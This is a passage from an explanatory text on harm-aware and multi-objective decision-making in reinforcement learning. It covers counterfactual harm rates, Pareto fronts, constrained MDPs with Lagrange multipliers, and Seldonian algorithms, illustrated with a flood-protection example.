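| Group | Well if they stay | Well if moved | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depends on equipment | 10% | 40% | 0 to 10% |
| Does not | 90% | 80% | 10 to 20% |
| All residents | 50% | 60% | 5 to 15% |

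The range has narrowed from 40 percentage points to 10, and the city now knows that moving everyone would harm someone. If it moved only those who depend on equipment, 65% of all residents would be well and the move would harm at most 5%. But even detailed information rarely determines the exact harm rate. Kallus shows that the data determine it only if, within almost every group the policy would treat differently, the outcome is certain under at least one of the two actions.

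Kallus applied the limits to a French experiment that offered unemployed people standard benefits, public counselling or private counselling, and recorded who found work within six months. On average, public counselling did slightly better than private. Without data on participants' characteristics, the lower limit on the share of people harmed by a switch from private to public counselling was zero. With those data, it was above zero, even after allowing for sampling error. This means some people would have found work within six months with private counselling but not with public, though the limits do not identify them.

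The same approach can apply conditional value at risk across people instead of years, by averaging the effect on the worst-affected share of the population. For yes-or-no outcomes, Kallus shows that this average can be calculated from the overall average effect and the harm rate. In the nursing-home trial without the equipment data, moving the worst-affected 40% of residents might leave their health unchanged or make every one of them unwell.

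### Two treatments with the same survival rate

Richens and colleagues argue that a policy needs to consider what would have happened otherwise. They compare two treatments for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom survive anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Survival is 80% with either, but only treatment 2 kills patients who would have lived without it. These patients are half of those it kills, or 10% of everyone treated.

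A trial of either drug would show 50% survival without treatment and 80% with it. These figures are compatible with any harm rate from 0 to 20%, so doctors would need other evidence, such as the causes of death, to tell the drugs apart.

To make a policy avoid harm, Richens and colleagues subtract a penalty from a person's utility U:

V = U − λh

Here h is the expected harm compared with a default action, given what happened, and λ sets how strongly the policy avoids that harm. With λ = 1, treatment 1 scores 0.8 and treatment 2 scores 0.7.

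This penalty differs from risk aversion based on variance or CVaR. In another example from the same paper, Alice has invested $80, with an expected return of $100 and a standard deviation of $100. Her software assistant can scale the investment up or down, cancel it and return the $80, or make a trade that adds $10 for certain. An assistant that penalises variance never chooses the trade. It enlarges the investment if the penalty is small and cancels it if the penalty is large, because it treats market swings as a result of its own actions. The trade can't harm Alice compared with leaving her investment alone, so a penalty on harm doesn't count against it.

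Richens and colleagues call an objective "factual" if it depends only on the situation, the action and the outcome, as an ordinary reward does. They call an action strictly harmful if another action does at least as well on average and causes less harm. They also prove that, for any factual objective, some change in how actions lead to outcomes will make the objective favour a strictly harmful action, even if the computer retrains on new data. The theorem assumes that the person's utility depends on outcomes, and not just on which action is taken.

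A designer could, for example, give deaths under treatment 2 a higher penalty than deaths under treatment 1. That works until circumstances change and treatment 1 becomes the one that kills patients who would otherwise have lived. The theorem shows that such a change is possible, but not that it is likely, and a hospital that noticed the change could revise the penalty. Moreover, the proposed alternative requires a causal model of what would have happened to each patient, and no trial can fully confirm such a model.

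The group's main application has the same weakness. It used a model, fitted to trial data, of how the antipsychotic aripiprazole reduces symptoms. The dose with the best average effect was 19.3 mg a day, and with λ = 100 the best dose fell to 17.3 mg. A lower dose could reduce expected harm by 90% while giving up only 2% of the average effect. "Harm" here means worse symptoms than without the drug, so it does not cover side effects as such. The figures also rely on the model's assumption that a patient's random fluctuation would have been the same at any dose.

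### Golf clubs, thieves and defaults

Philosophers have long objected to defining harm by comparison with what would otherwise have happened. Richens and colleagues discuss several standard cases, including one in which Alice decides not to give Bob a set of golf clubs that he would have enjoyed. He is worse off than if she had given them to him, yet few people would say she harmed him. If the default is that Alice gives nothing, the harm is zero. But if Alice works in a golf shop and Bob has already paid for the clubs, the default is that he gets them, and Alice harms him by keeping them. The formula gives the expected answer in both versions only because someone has already set the default by deciding what Alice owes Bob.

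Pre-emption is harder to handle. If Alice steals Bob's clubs a moment before Eve would have stolen them, the simple comparison finds no harm, because Bob would have lost them anyway. Richens and colleagues instead measure harm along a chosen causal path. They hold Eve's behaviour fixed at what it actually was, which was not stealing, and ask what Bob would have had if Alice had not stolen either. He would still have had his clubs, so on that path Alice harmed him.

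The choice of causal path is again a judgement. Suppose a thief takes $1 from Bob and thereby prevents another thief from taking $2. Most people would say the first thief harmed Bob. Now suppose someone shoots Bob to spare him death by torture, which nothing else could prevent. Many would say this did not harm him, although the causal structure is the same. A flood planner usually needs the total effect, because Harbour gains nothing if the city keeps a floodgate shut and the sea comes over the wall an hour later. A court deciding who must pay compensation may care more about the direct path.

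The computer scientists Sander Beckers, Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed a different definition, also in 2022. They replace the default action with a default level of utility. In a simple case without chance, as Richens and colleagues summarise it, an action harms someone if two conditions hold:

1. The person ends up below the default level.
2. Another available action would have left the person better off.

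Alice has not harmed Bob by not giving him golf clubs, because he is no worse off than he could reasonably expect to be. In the flood city, the definition works like a minimum standard that excludes losses nobody could have prevented. Richens and colleagues reply that the definition sometimes classifies harmless actions as harmful, and that it is too hard to compute for anything but simple models, which rules it out for their drug example. However, they are defending a rival definition that also requires someone to choose the default.

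### Unequal weights for harm and benefit

A computer can learn a cautious policy without knowing the exact harm rate. Ben-Michael, Imai and Jiang (2022), in *Policy Learning with Asymmetric Counterfactual Utilities*, give each person helped a weight g, each person harmed a weight l, and each treatment a cost c. Let τ be the average effect in a group and h its harm rate. The share helped is then τ + h, so treatment is worthwhile if g(τ + h) − lh − c is at least zero, or

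τ ≥ (l/g − 1)h + c/g

If harm and benefit have equal weight, the decision to treat depends only on the average gain, which an ordinary trial can measure, and not on the harm rate h. If harm counts twice as much as benefit and treatment costs nothing, treatment is justified only if the average gain is at least as large as h. In the nursing homes, the gain is 10% and h is between 0 and 40%, so the data are not enough to decide whether treatment is justified.

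Ben-Michael and colleagues choose the policy with the smallest worst-case shortfall relative to a comparison policy. The recommendation can depend on which comparison policy is used. Compared with everyone staying, moving everyone could be worse by 0.3 per resident, so the method recommends staying. Compared with moving everyone, staying could be worse by 0.1, so it recommends moving. Compared with the best possible policy, staying has a maximum regret of 0.1 and moving has one of 0.3, so it recommends staying. The equipment data remove the ambiguity. Under the same weights, residents who depend on equipment should move and the others should stay.

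The researchers tested the method on right heart catheterisation, a diagnostic procedure in which doctors thread a tube into the artery to the lungs. Their data covered 5,735 intensive-care patients, 2,184 of whom had the procedure. Patients were not randomly assigned to it, so the analysis assumes that the records contain everything that affected both the doctors' decision and the patient's survival. On average, the procedure raised the 30-day death rate by an estimated 4.5 percentage points.

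With equal weights, a simple rule recommended the procedure only for patients who had less than a 50% predicted chance of surviving two months and no instruction against resuscitation. As the weight on harm rose, the rule selected fewer patients and eventually none. In a version with more clinical variables, treating almost nobody could deny up to 25% of patients a procedure that would have saved them, while treating almost everybody could harm up to 30%. These are worst cases, and the true figures may be much lower.

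### A penalty at every step

Li and colleagues extend the idea to repeated decisions. They first estimate the harm rate of each recorded action compared with a reference action, and subtract β times that rate from the recorded outcome. They then apply a form of Q-learning to the adjusted records. A larger β makes the policy more cautious, and for a suitable β the result is the same as maximising the outcome under a limit on harm.

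To estimate a single harm rate instead of a range, Li and colleagues assume a particular statistical link, called a copula, between a person's two potential outcomes. In their main version, both outcomes follow bell curves with a correlation ρ that the user has to supply. If the treatments have averages r and r′ and standard deviations s and s′, the harm rate is

Φ( (r′ − r) / √( s² + s′² − 2ρss′ ) )

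where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard bell curve gives a value below z. Suppose a treatment is better by 5 points on average and both standard deviations are 10. The harm rate is 36% at ρ = 0, 31% at ρ = 0.5 and 13% at ρ = 0.9. As ρ approaches 1, it falls to zero. The data can't determine ρ, and Li and colleagues recommend trying several values.

The paper tests the method on 8,916 simulated HIV patients over 60 months, although it calls the dataset real-world. The ranges below cover three values of ρ.

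| Policy | Outcome | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Past treatment | 3.35 | 0.383 |
| Ignores harm | 6.06 | 0.268 |
| Penalty β = 3 | 5.32 to 5.70 | 0.122 to 0.130 |
| Penalty β = 5 | 5.09 to 5.25 | 0.081 to 0.113 |
| Penalty β = 7 | 4.90 to 5.10 | 0.065 to 0.077 |

Li and colleagues report that the larger penalties reduce harm by about 70% with a comparable outcome. In their figures, harm falls by 58% to 76% and the outcome by 13% to 19%, so patients might not consider the outcome comparable. The policy that ignores harm has the same harm rate, 0.268, at every ρ, although the formula depends on ρ. The evaluation therefore seems to have measured harm with one fixed value of ρ, which would make the test of different values less informative than it looks. The method also judges harm by the immediate outcome at each step, so a drug that makes patients feel worse this month and much better next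 year still counts as harmful this month.

### A guarantee without a model of harm

Jin and Egami avoid assumptions about how a person's two outcomes are related. Their method treats a new person only if there is strong enough evidence against the hypothesis that treatment would harm them. The user chooses a limit α, and the method guarantees

P( the policy treats the person and the treatment harms them ) ≤ α

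The method scores the new person and computes a p-value by comparing that score with the scores of earlier participants. If the p-value is at most α, the policy recommends treatment. Nobody knows which earlier participants the treatment harmed or would have harmed, so the method uses observable proxies. For instance, an untreated person who did well meets one of the two conditions for harm. To avoid needless caution, the method calibrates the p-value on records from whichever arm of the trial gives the sharper proxy.

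In a randomised experiment with yes-or-no outcomes, the guarantee holds for any sample size, even if the predictions are poor, provided that the new person comes from the same population as the participants. Good predictions let the policy treat more people within the limit. If the data come from records of ordinary practice, the guarantee holds only approximately, in large samples, and requires a good model of either who received treatment or the outcomes. Jin and Egami also applied the method to an AI intervention to reduce belief in conspiracy theories, and report that it kept the harm rate tightly controlled. Nobody can observe individual harm, so real data can support such a claim only through bounds on the harm rate, like Kallus's.

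With α = 5%, the policy would harm at most 50 of every 1,000 people on average. Those 1,000 include people it doesn't treat, so if it treats only 100, it could harm half of them and still meet the guarantee. Jin and Egami point out that treating a random 5% of people would also satisfy the condition. The guarantee also doesn't limit the harm of going without treatment, because no treatment is the baseline.

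### Fewer people harmed or a better average

Medicine's principle of "do no harm" is the usual argument for accepting a lower average. Richens and colleagues cite the philosopher W. D. Ross for the view that a doctor's duty not to harm patients comes before the duty to benefit them. They also say doctors systematically prefer treatment 1 to treatment 2. Jin and Egami add that an automated rule may repeat the same harmful decision many times, so public trust depends on limiting how often it harms people.

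Treatment 1 is an easy case because avoiding harm involves no trade-off. The nursing home decision is harder when the city does not yet have the equipment data. If the city counts harm double and assumes the worst, it leaves everybody in place, and 100 more residents in every 1,000 are unwell a month later than if it had moved them. No resident could have known in advance whether the move would harm or help them. On the information available, each had a 60% chance of being well if moved and 50% if not, so a resident who cared only about staying well would have chosen to move. Harsanyi's argument for maximising the average supports the same choice.

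Philosophers such as Shelly Kagan and Jonathan Bennett deny that causing harm is in itself worse than allowing it. Ben Bradley, who discussed many of the puzzle cases about harm, concluded that moral theory would do better without the concept.

Defenders of giving harm extra weight can reply that residents may care about more than their chances of survival. A family may find it worse to lose a parent in an evacuation the city ordered than in a storm, and a policy that respects people's preferences should then count the difference. This reply works only if the people affected hold that view. The city could describe both options to its nursing-home residents and ask them. Patients in intensive care are often unconscious, so someone else has to decide how much worse it is to cause a death than to fail to prevent one.

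## Keeping several objectives apart

City council members can agree that money and days without services both matter, but disagree about how many dollars it is worth spending to spare one person a day without services. Ordinary reinforcement learning requires that number before training starts. Multi-objective reinforcement learning keeps a separate score for each objective and can compute several policies that balance them differently, so the council can see what each policy would do before choosing one.

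### A reward with several entries

The reward at each step becomes a vector, a list with one number per objective. In the flood city, the two numbers are the dollars lost and the person-days without services, both counted as negative. The expected return of a policy is also a pair of numbers, so it is not always obvious which of two policies is better.

One policy dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of policies that no other policy dominates. The table adds plan E, a low wall for part of Harbour. (Plan D drops out because the example never gave it a cost.)

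| Plan | Average cost per year | Average person-days per year | On the Pareto front? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: protects Hill | $5m | 3,200 | Yes |
| B: protects Harbour | $7m | 1,300 | Yes |
| C: A plus insurance | $6m | 3,200 | No, A dominates it |
| E: low wall for part of Harbour | $6.5m | 2,500 | Yes |

*A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) describes how engineers usually avoid such tables. For a reservoir, an engineer might set a large penalty for floods, a reward for electricity and a penalty for unmet irrigation needs. The engineer then trains a policy, looks at what it does, and adjusts these weights until the behaviour seems acceptable. This procedure tries only a few of the possible compromises, so the result can be far from the best one. The effects of changing the weights are also hard to predict, because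 doubling the reward for electricity need not double the output. The engineer also ends up guessing what the government wants.

A single score also explains little. If a robot breaks a vase, a scalar reward can only show that swerving would have scored 3.451 lower. With separate objectives, the owner could learn that swerving would have saved the vase but raised the chance of hitting the dog by 0.5%, and could then dispute either that estimate or the priority given to the dog. Hayes and colleagues cite two studies of a vehicle clutch that had to engage quickly and smoothly as evidence that the usual procedure misses good policies. The first study used one combined reward and got acceptable results, but the second compared several ways of combining the two aims and found better policies.

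### One policy, or one for every price

If the council does agree on a price, say $2,000 per person-day, a single-policy algorithm is enough. It works like Q-learning, except that each Q(s, a) is a vector:

1. In state s, take an action a and record the reward vector r and the new state s′.
2. For each action available in s′, compute the weighted sum w · Q(s′, a′), where w holds the price of each objective. Call the best action a*.
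3. Move every entry of the old estimate a fraction η of the way towards the new evidence: Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [ r + γ Q(s′, a*) − Q(s, a) ].
4. Repeat, and at the end recommend the action with the highest w · Q(s, a) in each state.

Multiplying the third step by w gives ordinary Q-learning on the weighted reward, so the recommendations are the same. The only gain is that the council can see the expected cost and person-days behind each recommendation.

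If nobody knows the price, the computer can look for a coverage set. As *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making* (2019) defines it, a set C of policies is a coverage set if, for every utility function u that a user might have,

max over π in C of u(V^π) = max over all π of u(V^π)

where V^π is the vector of expected returns. A utility function turns the vector into one number. When the users' utility functions are all weighted sums, researchers call the result a convex coverage set, and for the flood city it consists of plans A and B. *On Generalization Across Environments In Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) contrasts this approach with computing the whole Pareto front. A coverage set can be much smaller, but the designer has to know in advance what form the users' utility functions take.

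The Envelope algorithm learns a convex coverage set with one neural network. Siddique, Li and Cao (2026), in *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, build on it, and its main steps are these:

1. Draw weights at random, for example a price of $500 per person-day, and give them to the network together with the state.
2. The network estimates a vector of future returns for each action, on the assumption that later decisions also follow these weights.
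3. Usually take the action with the best weighted sum, and store the reward vector and the new state.
4. Pair the stored steps with freshly drawn weights and update the estimates for those weights too.

The fourth step greatly reduces the amount of simulation needed. The price does not affect how much water a storm brings, so a storm simulated at $500 also improves the policy for $2,000. After training, the council can enter any price and get a recommendation immediately.

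*Pareto Conditioned Networks* (2022) proposes a network that takes a desired result as input instead of a weight. A user could ask for $6.5m and 2,500 person-days, and the network predicts the actions that lead to that result.

### The plan that no price selects

Plan B still beats plan A at any price above about $1,053 per person-day. Plan E beats plan A only above $2,143 and beats plan B only below $417. No price satisfies both conditions, so no weighted sum selects plan E, even though no other plan in the table dominates it. Even at the most favourable price, $1,053, plan E is about $760,000 a year worse than plans A and B.

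On a chart of cost against person-days, plan E lies on the side of the straight line between A and B that is farther from the ideal. Weighted sums find only the corners of the front that bulge towards the ideal, so they never select E. If the council raises the price gradually, the recommendation stays at plan A and then jumps to plan B. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Using Routed Ensembles and Trajectory Attribution* (2026) reports the same sudden shifts on fronts that bend away from the ideal. Its method learns a few basis policies and sends each case to whichever gives the highest reward.

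Whether the city loses anything by missing plan E depends on whether it may choose a plan by lottery. A lottery with a 25% chance of plan A and a 75% chance of plan B costs the same $6.5m on average as plan E, but averages only 1,775 person-days. Osika, Zatarain Salazar and colleagues (2023), in *What Lies beyond the Pareto Front?*, warn that a Pareto set can be wrong when such mixtures are possible and the computation ignores them. For a decision that recurs every week, such as where to station pumps, alternating between two policies is a sensible way to get the average. But a city builds a sea wall only once, so after the lottery it has either plan A or plan B, and a council that wanted something in between has reason to prefer plan E.

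The council can make plan E selectable in several ways. It can, for example, set a threshold and ask for the cheapest plan with at most 3,000 person-days a year, which is plan E. With a threshold of 2,400, the answer would be plan B. *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Vamplew, Foale and colleagues, 2024) describes policies that shift their emphasis to another objective once the first reaches a satisfactory level, which has a similar effect.

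Lexicographic order ranks the objectives and uses a lower one only to break ties in a higher one. With person-days first, it ranks plan A above plan C because they tie on person-days and plan A is cheaper. When plans do not tie, it selects the one with fewer person-days, even if the difference is a single person-day, however much more it costs. Few councils mean this when they say that people come first. A threshold makes the rule more reasonable. All plans below 3,000 person-days then count as equal, and the rule selects the cheapest of them.

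A nonlinear utility function can also select plan E. One common choice scores each plan by its larger shortfall from the best value on either objective, measured as a share of the gap between A and B, so lower is better. Plans A and B each score 1 because each is the worse of the two on one objective. Plan E falls short by 75% on cost and 63% on person-days, so it scores 0.75 and is selected. An even lottery between A and B would score 0.5 if the council applies the formula to the averages (the SER order), but 1 if it applies the formula after the draw (the ESR order).

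### A few policies for every view of fairness

The same difficulty arises when the objectives are the benefits of different groups and it is undecided how much priority the worst-off should get. The p-means cover a range of answers, from the average at p = 1 to the worst-off group alone at p = −∞. In *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*, Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2025) compute a portfolio, a small set of policies that covers this whole range approximately. If the user sets the approximation factor α to 0.9, the portfolio must contain, for every p in the range, a policy that reaches at least 90% of the best achievable p-mean.

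The algorithm moves upwards through the values of p:

1. Start at p₀ = −ln N / ln(1/α), where N is the number of groups. For two districts and α = 0.9, this is about −6.6. At that value the worst-off group always has at least 90% of the p-mean, so the best policy for p₀ is good enough for every lower p as well.
2. Compute the best policy for the current p and add it to the portfolio.
3. Search, by repeated halving, for a higher value up to which this policy still reaches the factor α. A p-mean never falls as p rises, so it is enough to compare the policy's score at the bottom of an interval with the best possible score at the top.
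4. Continue from that higher value until the portfolio covers everything up to p = 1.

Kim and colleagues prove that the size of the portfolio grows at most in proportion to ln κ / ln(1/α), where κ is the highest possible reward divided by the lowest. The bound does not depend on the number of groups, which helps a city with many districts. But it requires every reward to be positive. If a day without services counts as zero, κ is infinite and the bound sets no limit, so the designer has to give such a day some small positive value. The proof also assumes that the computer finds the exact best policy for each p it tries.

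The experiments tested the method on a simulated taxi with four routes, simulated disaster aid for 12 clusters of neighbourhoods, and data from ARMMAN, an Indian organisation that sends health messages to mothers and has limited staff to call them. For portfolios of three policies, the table shows the lowest share of the best p-mean across all tested values of p.

| Method | Disaster aid | Health calls | Taxi |
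|---|---|---|---|
| Portfolio algorithm | 0.937 | 0.982 | 0.97 |
| Best policies for three random values of p | 0.892 | 0.929 | 0.65 |
| Three random policies | 0.591 | 0.589 | 0.54 |

Careful spacing of the p values made a large difference only in the taxi test. In the other two, policies optimised for random values of p came fairly close. No portfolio needed more than 10 policies to get near 1. In all three tests, "best" meant the best of a finite collection of policies trained beforehand. The search can also take a lot of computation. For the health calls, finding seven policies took 69 rounds of optimisation, while a quicker version without the guarantee reached 0.990 in seven rounds.

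A portfolio that is nearly optimal by this standard can still omit a choice that people would want to see, because two policies with almost equal welfare can harm very different people. When plans B and D are compared by days with services, plan B scores higher for most values of p, and at p = 1 it scores 23.5 against plan D's 24. A portfolio containing only plan B would therefore satisfy a guarantee of 97%, but the council would not see plan D, which spares Hill completely at Harbour's expense.

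Siddique and colleagues cover a range of weights in a different way, by replacing the weighted sum in the Envelope algorithm with generalised Gini welfare. A second version adds the rewards so far to the state. They show why with an example of two users who have already received 10 and 0. With 0.8 of the weight on the worse-off user, and counting only new rewards, an action that gives each user 5 scores 5, while one that gives the second user 10 scores 2. When past rewards are included, the first action brings the totals to 15 and 5 and scores 7, while the second brings them to 10 and 10 and scores 10. A third version also allows random choices between actions.

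The test problems were protecting sea otters and the abalone they eat, collecting resources on a grid, and advertising seven products online. The new methods had the highest Gini welfare in all three, as expected, since they were trained to maximise it and the rival methods were not. More informatively, the version with random choices also did well on hypervolume, which measures how much of the space of possible results a set of policies covers. This version scored 2.91 on the conservation problem, against 2.82 for the best rival and 2.35 for the original Envelope algorithm. For advertising, the differences were far smaller than the variation between runs.

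The paper's claim that a convex coverage set always contains a fairest policy holds only if the set includes random mixtures of policies. In the shelter example, two people could share a place at 0.4 each. With Gini weights of ⅔ and ⅓, sharing scores 0.4 and giving the place to one person scores 0.33, so sharing is fairer. Yet no weighted sum selects sharing, because giving the place to one person or the other always scores at least 0.5. Adding a coin toss for the place to the set makes the claim hold, but this helps only if people accept a fair chance instead of a fair result.

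### A reservoir in Vietnam

Reservoirs have long been a test case because the goals of operating them conflict. A full reservoir generates more electricity and supplies water to more farms, but it has less room to hold floodwater. In 2013 Andrea Castelletti, Francesca Pianosi and Marcello Restelli applied multi-objective reinforcement learning to the Hoa Binh reservoir on the Da River in Vietnam, where operators have to balance hydropower against downstream flooding.

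Researchers had usually chosen weights for the objectives, optimised, and repeated the process with other weights, which gives a few scattered points on the front. Castelletti and colleagues made the weights an input of the learned value function, much as the Envelope algorithm later did, so that one training run covered every weighting. The resulting front was about as accurate as one from repeated separate runs. The method also performed better than a direct search for good operating rules when the form of those rules wasn't known beforehand, though direct search was slightly more accurate when the form was known.

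These results measure how well a computer can approximate the Pareto front in simulation. They do not show whether operators would make better choices if they could see it.

### What people do with a front

The number of undominated plans grows quickly with the number of objectives. If a computer generates 1,000 plans with random, unrelated scores, on average 7 or 8 are undominated with two objectives, about 29 with three and about 157 with five. Real objectives are related, but Osika and colleagues also put the typical set for five objectives in the hundreds. They find that even three or four objectives can be overwhelming for a decision-maker, who usually wants one plan.

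Analysts use several methods to make a front readable. In a parallel coordinates plot, each objective has its own vertical axis and each policy is a line that crosses all of them, but the lines are hard to tell apart when there are many policies. Clustering groups similar policies so that people can start with one from each group. A decision tree can turn the set into rules, for example that every plan below 2,000 person-days raises the Harbour wall. *TREX* (2026) reports that users most often choose from the scores alone. Its own method links each trade-off to recognisable patterns in what a policy does. That seems useful for a council, since two plans with the same scores may close different roads.

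There is little evidence that keeping objectives apart improves decisions. *Improving Visualization Design for Effective Multi-Objective Decision Making* (Dy, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2022) compared four types of chart. People were faster with heat maps, but no chart type clearly made them more accurate. The results also suggested that people consider only a limited number of dimensions, whatever the chart shows. Frequent users of charts did better, so training may help.

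In the 2019 study *Human Interpretation of Trade-Off Diagrams in Multi-Objective Problems*, Oprean, Spence and colleagues asked 142 people to make nine decisions about how much waste a factory should release into a lake. Releasing more waste raised income but made the water dirtier and increased the risk of tipping the lake into a worse state. Half the participants moved sliders and saw the trade-off diagram change, while the others saw six fixed examples. The score was the share of randomly generated strategies that lay further from the Pareto front than the participant's choice, so choosing at random would score 0.5 on average.

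With two objectives and two sliders, the interactive group scored 0.74 and the other group 0.55. With three objectives and two sliders, the interactive group scored 0.43, which is worse than chance, and the other group 0.57. In the hardest task, with three objectives and three sliders, the interactive display made no significant difference.

Participants earned more the closer they came to the front, so the study did not test whether they found the point on it that suited their values. It did show that the display influenced which objective participants favoured. In the two-objective tasks, the interactive group favoured water quality more often than the group with fixed examples. Oprean and colleagues suspect that moving the sliders made people notice the lake's tipping point. Their choices may have been better informed, but the result also means that whoever designs the display has some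 influence over the outcome.

*Visual Analysis for Multi Attribute Choice* (Cibulski, 2024) reports that specialists found PAVED, a program for exploring Pareto fronts, useful for their everyday decisions, and it reports adoptions four years later. A city council is a different audience from these specialists, and Osika and colleagues note that most such tools are for experts. They add that researchers mostly rely on assumptions or anecdotes about what decision-makers need. *From Information to Choice* (Oral et al., 2023) surveyed 88 visualisation tools for decisions and found a notable lack of tools that help people work out their own preferences.

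### Who chose the columns

Hayes and colleagues want engineers to stop making trade-offs that belong to governments and other decision-makers. Vamplew and colleagues likewise argue that offering a set of policies can leave the final decision to the user. Showing options first also makes psychological sense, because people often form their preferences only when they face a choice. A council that sees plans A, B and E learns that $2m a year buys 1,900 person-days with services, which it can debate more sensibly than an abstract price.

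But the council did not choose the table's columns. Plan C is missing from the front because the table lists only average cost and average person-days. Adding a third column for the cost in a storm year would put plan C back on the front. The person-days column adds the two districts together, so it does not show that Hill is worse off under plan B than under plan A. In the Nile basin, which Osika and colleagues use as an example, negotiators could see who makes concessions if water shortages in Egypt and Sudan were separate objectives, but not if they were combined into a single objective for "downstream shortages".

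Vamplew and colleagues accept that designers also set the discount factor and decide how to summarise uncertain outcomes, and they propose offering people choices about these as well. A computer could train one policy for each of several discount factors, or for several levels of CVaR, and let people compare the results. This would let people examine more of the designer's judgements, but every added choice multiplies the number of policies, and people already struggle with three objectives. Somebody then has to shorten the list and decide which differences are too small to show.

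Keeping objectives separate therefore lets the council decide how to trade one against another, which is a large part of the dispute in the flood city. The choice of what to count is still made before training, so residents of Hill who want their losses to be a separate objective have to ask before then. An analyst can still calculate Hill's losses under each plan on the front afterwards, but the training will not have searched for plans that treat Hill better.

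## Harms as limits that a policy may not cross

A council may agree on a maximum number of days without services even if it cannot agree on the monetary value of each day. During training, an algorithm can then search for the cheapest policy that stays within that limit.

### A limit and its price

The usual framework is the constrained Markov decision process, which Eitan Altman set out in a 1999 book. At each step the policy receives a harm signal c as well as a reward r, and there is a limit d on the harm. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give the most popular version:

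maximise E[ Σ γᵗ rₜ ] subject to E[ Σ γᵗ cₜ ] ≤ d

Suppose the flood city caps Harbour's average harm at 1,500 person-days a year. Plan A leads to 3,000 and plan B to 500, so plan A is not allowed and plan B does more than the limit requires. The cheapest solution is a lottery that selects plan A with probability p:

3,000p + 500(1 − p) ≤ 1,500, so p ≤ 0.4

With p = 0.4 the average cost is $6.2m a year, against $7m for plan B alone.

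To find such a policy with ordinary learning methods, the computer puts a price λ on harm, known as a Lagrange multiplier:

L(π, λ) = cost(π) + λ( harm(π) − d )

For a fixed λ this is an ordinary problem with the reward r − λc, provided that reward and harm have the same discount factor. The computer then alternates between two steps, which *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) describes:

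1. **Policy update.** Keep λ fixed and improve the policy for the reward r − λc.
2. **Multiplier update.** Measure the policy's harm and adjust the price: λ ← max( 0, λ + η(harm − d) ).

The price rises when the policy exceeds the limit and falls when the policy is below it. Suppose η is 0.3, so each person-day above the limit adds 30 cents to the price, and suppose every policy update finds the cheapest plan at the current price. At a price of zero, that is plan A, which exceeds the limit by 1,500 person-days, so the price rises to $450 and then to $900. Plan B is then cheaper and is 1,000 person-days below the limit, so the price drops to $600 and the policy returns to plan A. From then on, the price cycles through $900 (plan B), $600 (plan A), $1,050 (plan B), $750 (plan A) and $1,200 (plan B).

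Training never settles on one plan, but it produces plan A in two rounds out of five, which matches the 40% that the city wanted. *A Primal-Dual Approach to Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2021) notes that methods of this type generally need this kind of averaging over rounds. A team that deploys only the policy from the last round might get plan A, which causes twice the permitted harm.

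The price at which the two plans tie is $800, because plan B costs $2m more and saves Harbour 2,500 person-days. It means that relaxing the limit by one person-day would save the city $800 a year. A council that refused to name a price can therefore read off the one its limit implies. ($800 is less than the $1,050 at which plan B pays for itself overall, because this limit ignores Hill's extra losses.)

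*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) gives the theoretical justification, which is that the best result under a limit on harm equals the best result with the right penalty on harm. In the flood city, this equality holds only if the council can choose between plans by lottery. If it insists on a single plan, the cheapest one that complies is plan B, and the penalty version of the problem understates its cost by $0.8m.

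### What a limit on the average lets through

The lottery selects plan A 40% of the time and a storm comes in 10% of years, so in 4% of years Harbour's residents still lose 30,000 person-days of services. The limit allows this because milder years bring the average down. For a sea wall, the city holds the lottery only once, so there is a 40% chance that it gets plan A permanently. Harbour's average harm would then be 3,000 person-days a year, which exceeds the limit, even though the city met the limit before the draw.

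Other limits restrict the bad years more directly. The table shows how much of plan A each limit allows if the city repeats the lottery every year. As before, CVaR is the average over the stated share of worst years.

| Limit on Harbour's yearly loss | Largest share of plan A | Average cost | Years with 30,000 person-days lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of at most 1,500 | 40% | $6.2m | 4% |
| CVaR over the worst 5% of at most 15,000 | 20% | $6.6m | 2% |
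| At most a 1% chance of more than 10,000 | 10% | $6.8m | 1% |
| Never more than 10,000 | 0 | $7m | 0 |

The order depends on the numbers chosen. A limit of 15,000 on the CVaR over the worst 10% of years would allow exactly as much of plan A as the average limit, because all of Harbour's losses fall in those years.

Like value at risk, the limit on probability does not reflect how far a loss exceeds 10,000. It also needs a time span, because a 1% chance each year of exceeding that amount becomes a 26% chance of exceeding it at least once in thirty years. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead requires the system to stay within safe states for the whole period with probability at least 1 − δ. If δ is 1% for thirty years, the yearly chance has to be about 1 in 3,000, which rules out almost all of plan A.

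Limits on the chance of a bad year over a whole period are hard to compute. Wachi and colleagues describe a common workaround, which is to limit the expected number of bad years instead, using the Lagrangian method. This works because the chance of at least one bad year can't exceed the expected number. The substitute limit is stricter than necessary, particularly when bad years cluster.

A limit can also apply at every step instead of to a total. This matters for harms that later good years cannot repair, such as a hospital losing power. The strictest of these limits must hold with probability 1, which *Saute RL* (2022) describes as much stronger than a limit on the average or on CVaR. Its method adds a safety budget to the state, so the policy can account for how much harm it may still cause. But that probability is calculated within the model, which here includes no storm that overtops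 plan B's wall.

### Testing a policy before anyone uses it

The city has to estimate all these averages and probabilities from data, and a policy that respects a limit in old records may break it with new people. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, therefore placed the requirement on the algorithm that produces the policy:

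Pr( g(a(D)) ≤ 0 ) ≥ 1 − δ

Here D is the data and a(D) is the policy that the algorithm returns. The user supplies g, a measure of unwanted behaviour that is positive when there is too much of it, and δ, the acceptable chance of failure. Algorithms that meet this requirement are "Seldonian", after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. They typically work as follows:

1. Split the data into two parts.
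2. Use one part to find a candidate policy that scores well and seems likely to pass the test.
3. Use the other part to calculate an upper confidence bound on g for that candidate.
4. Return the candidate if the bound is acceptable, and otherwise return "no solution found".

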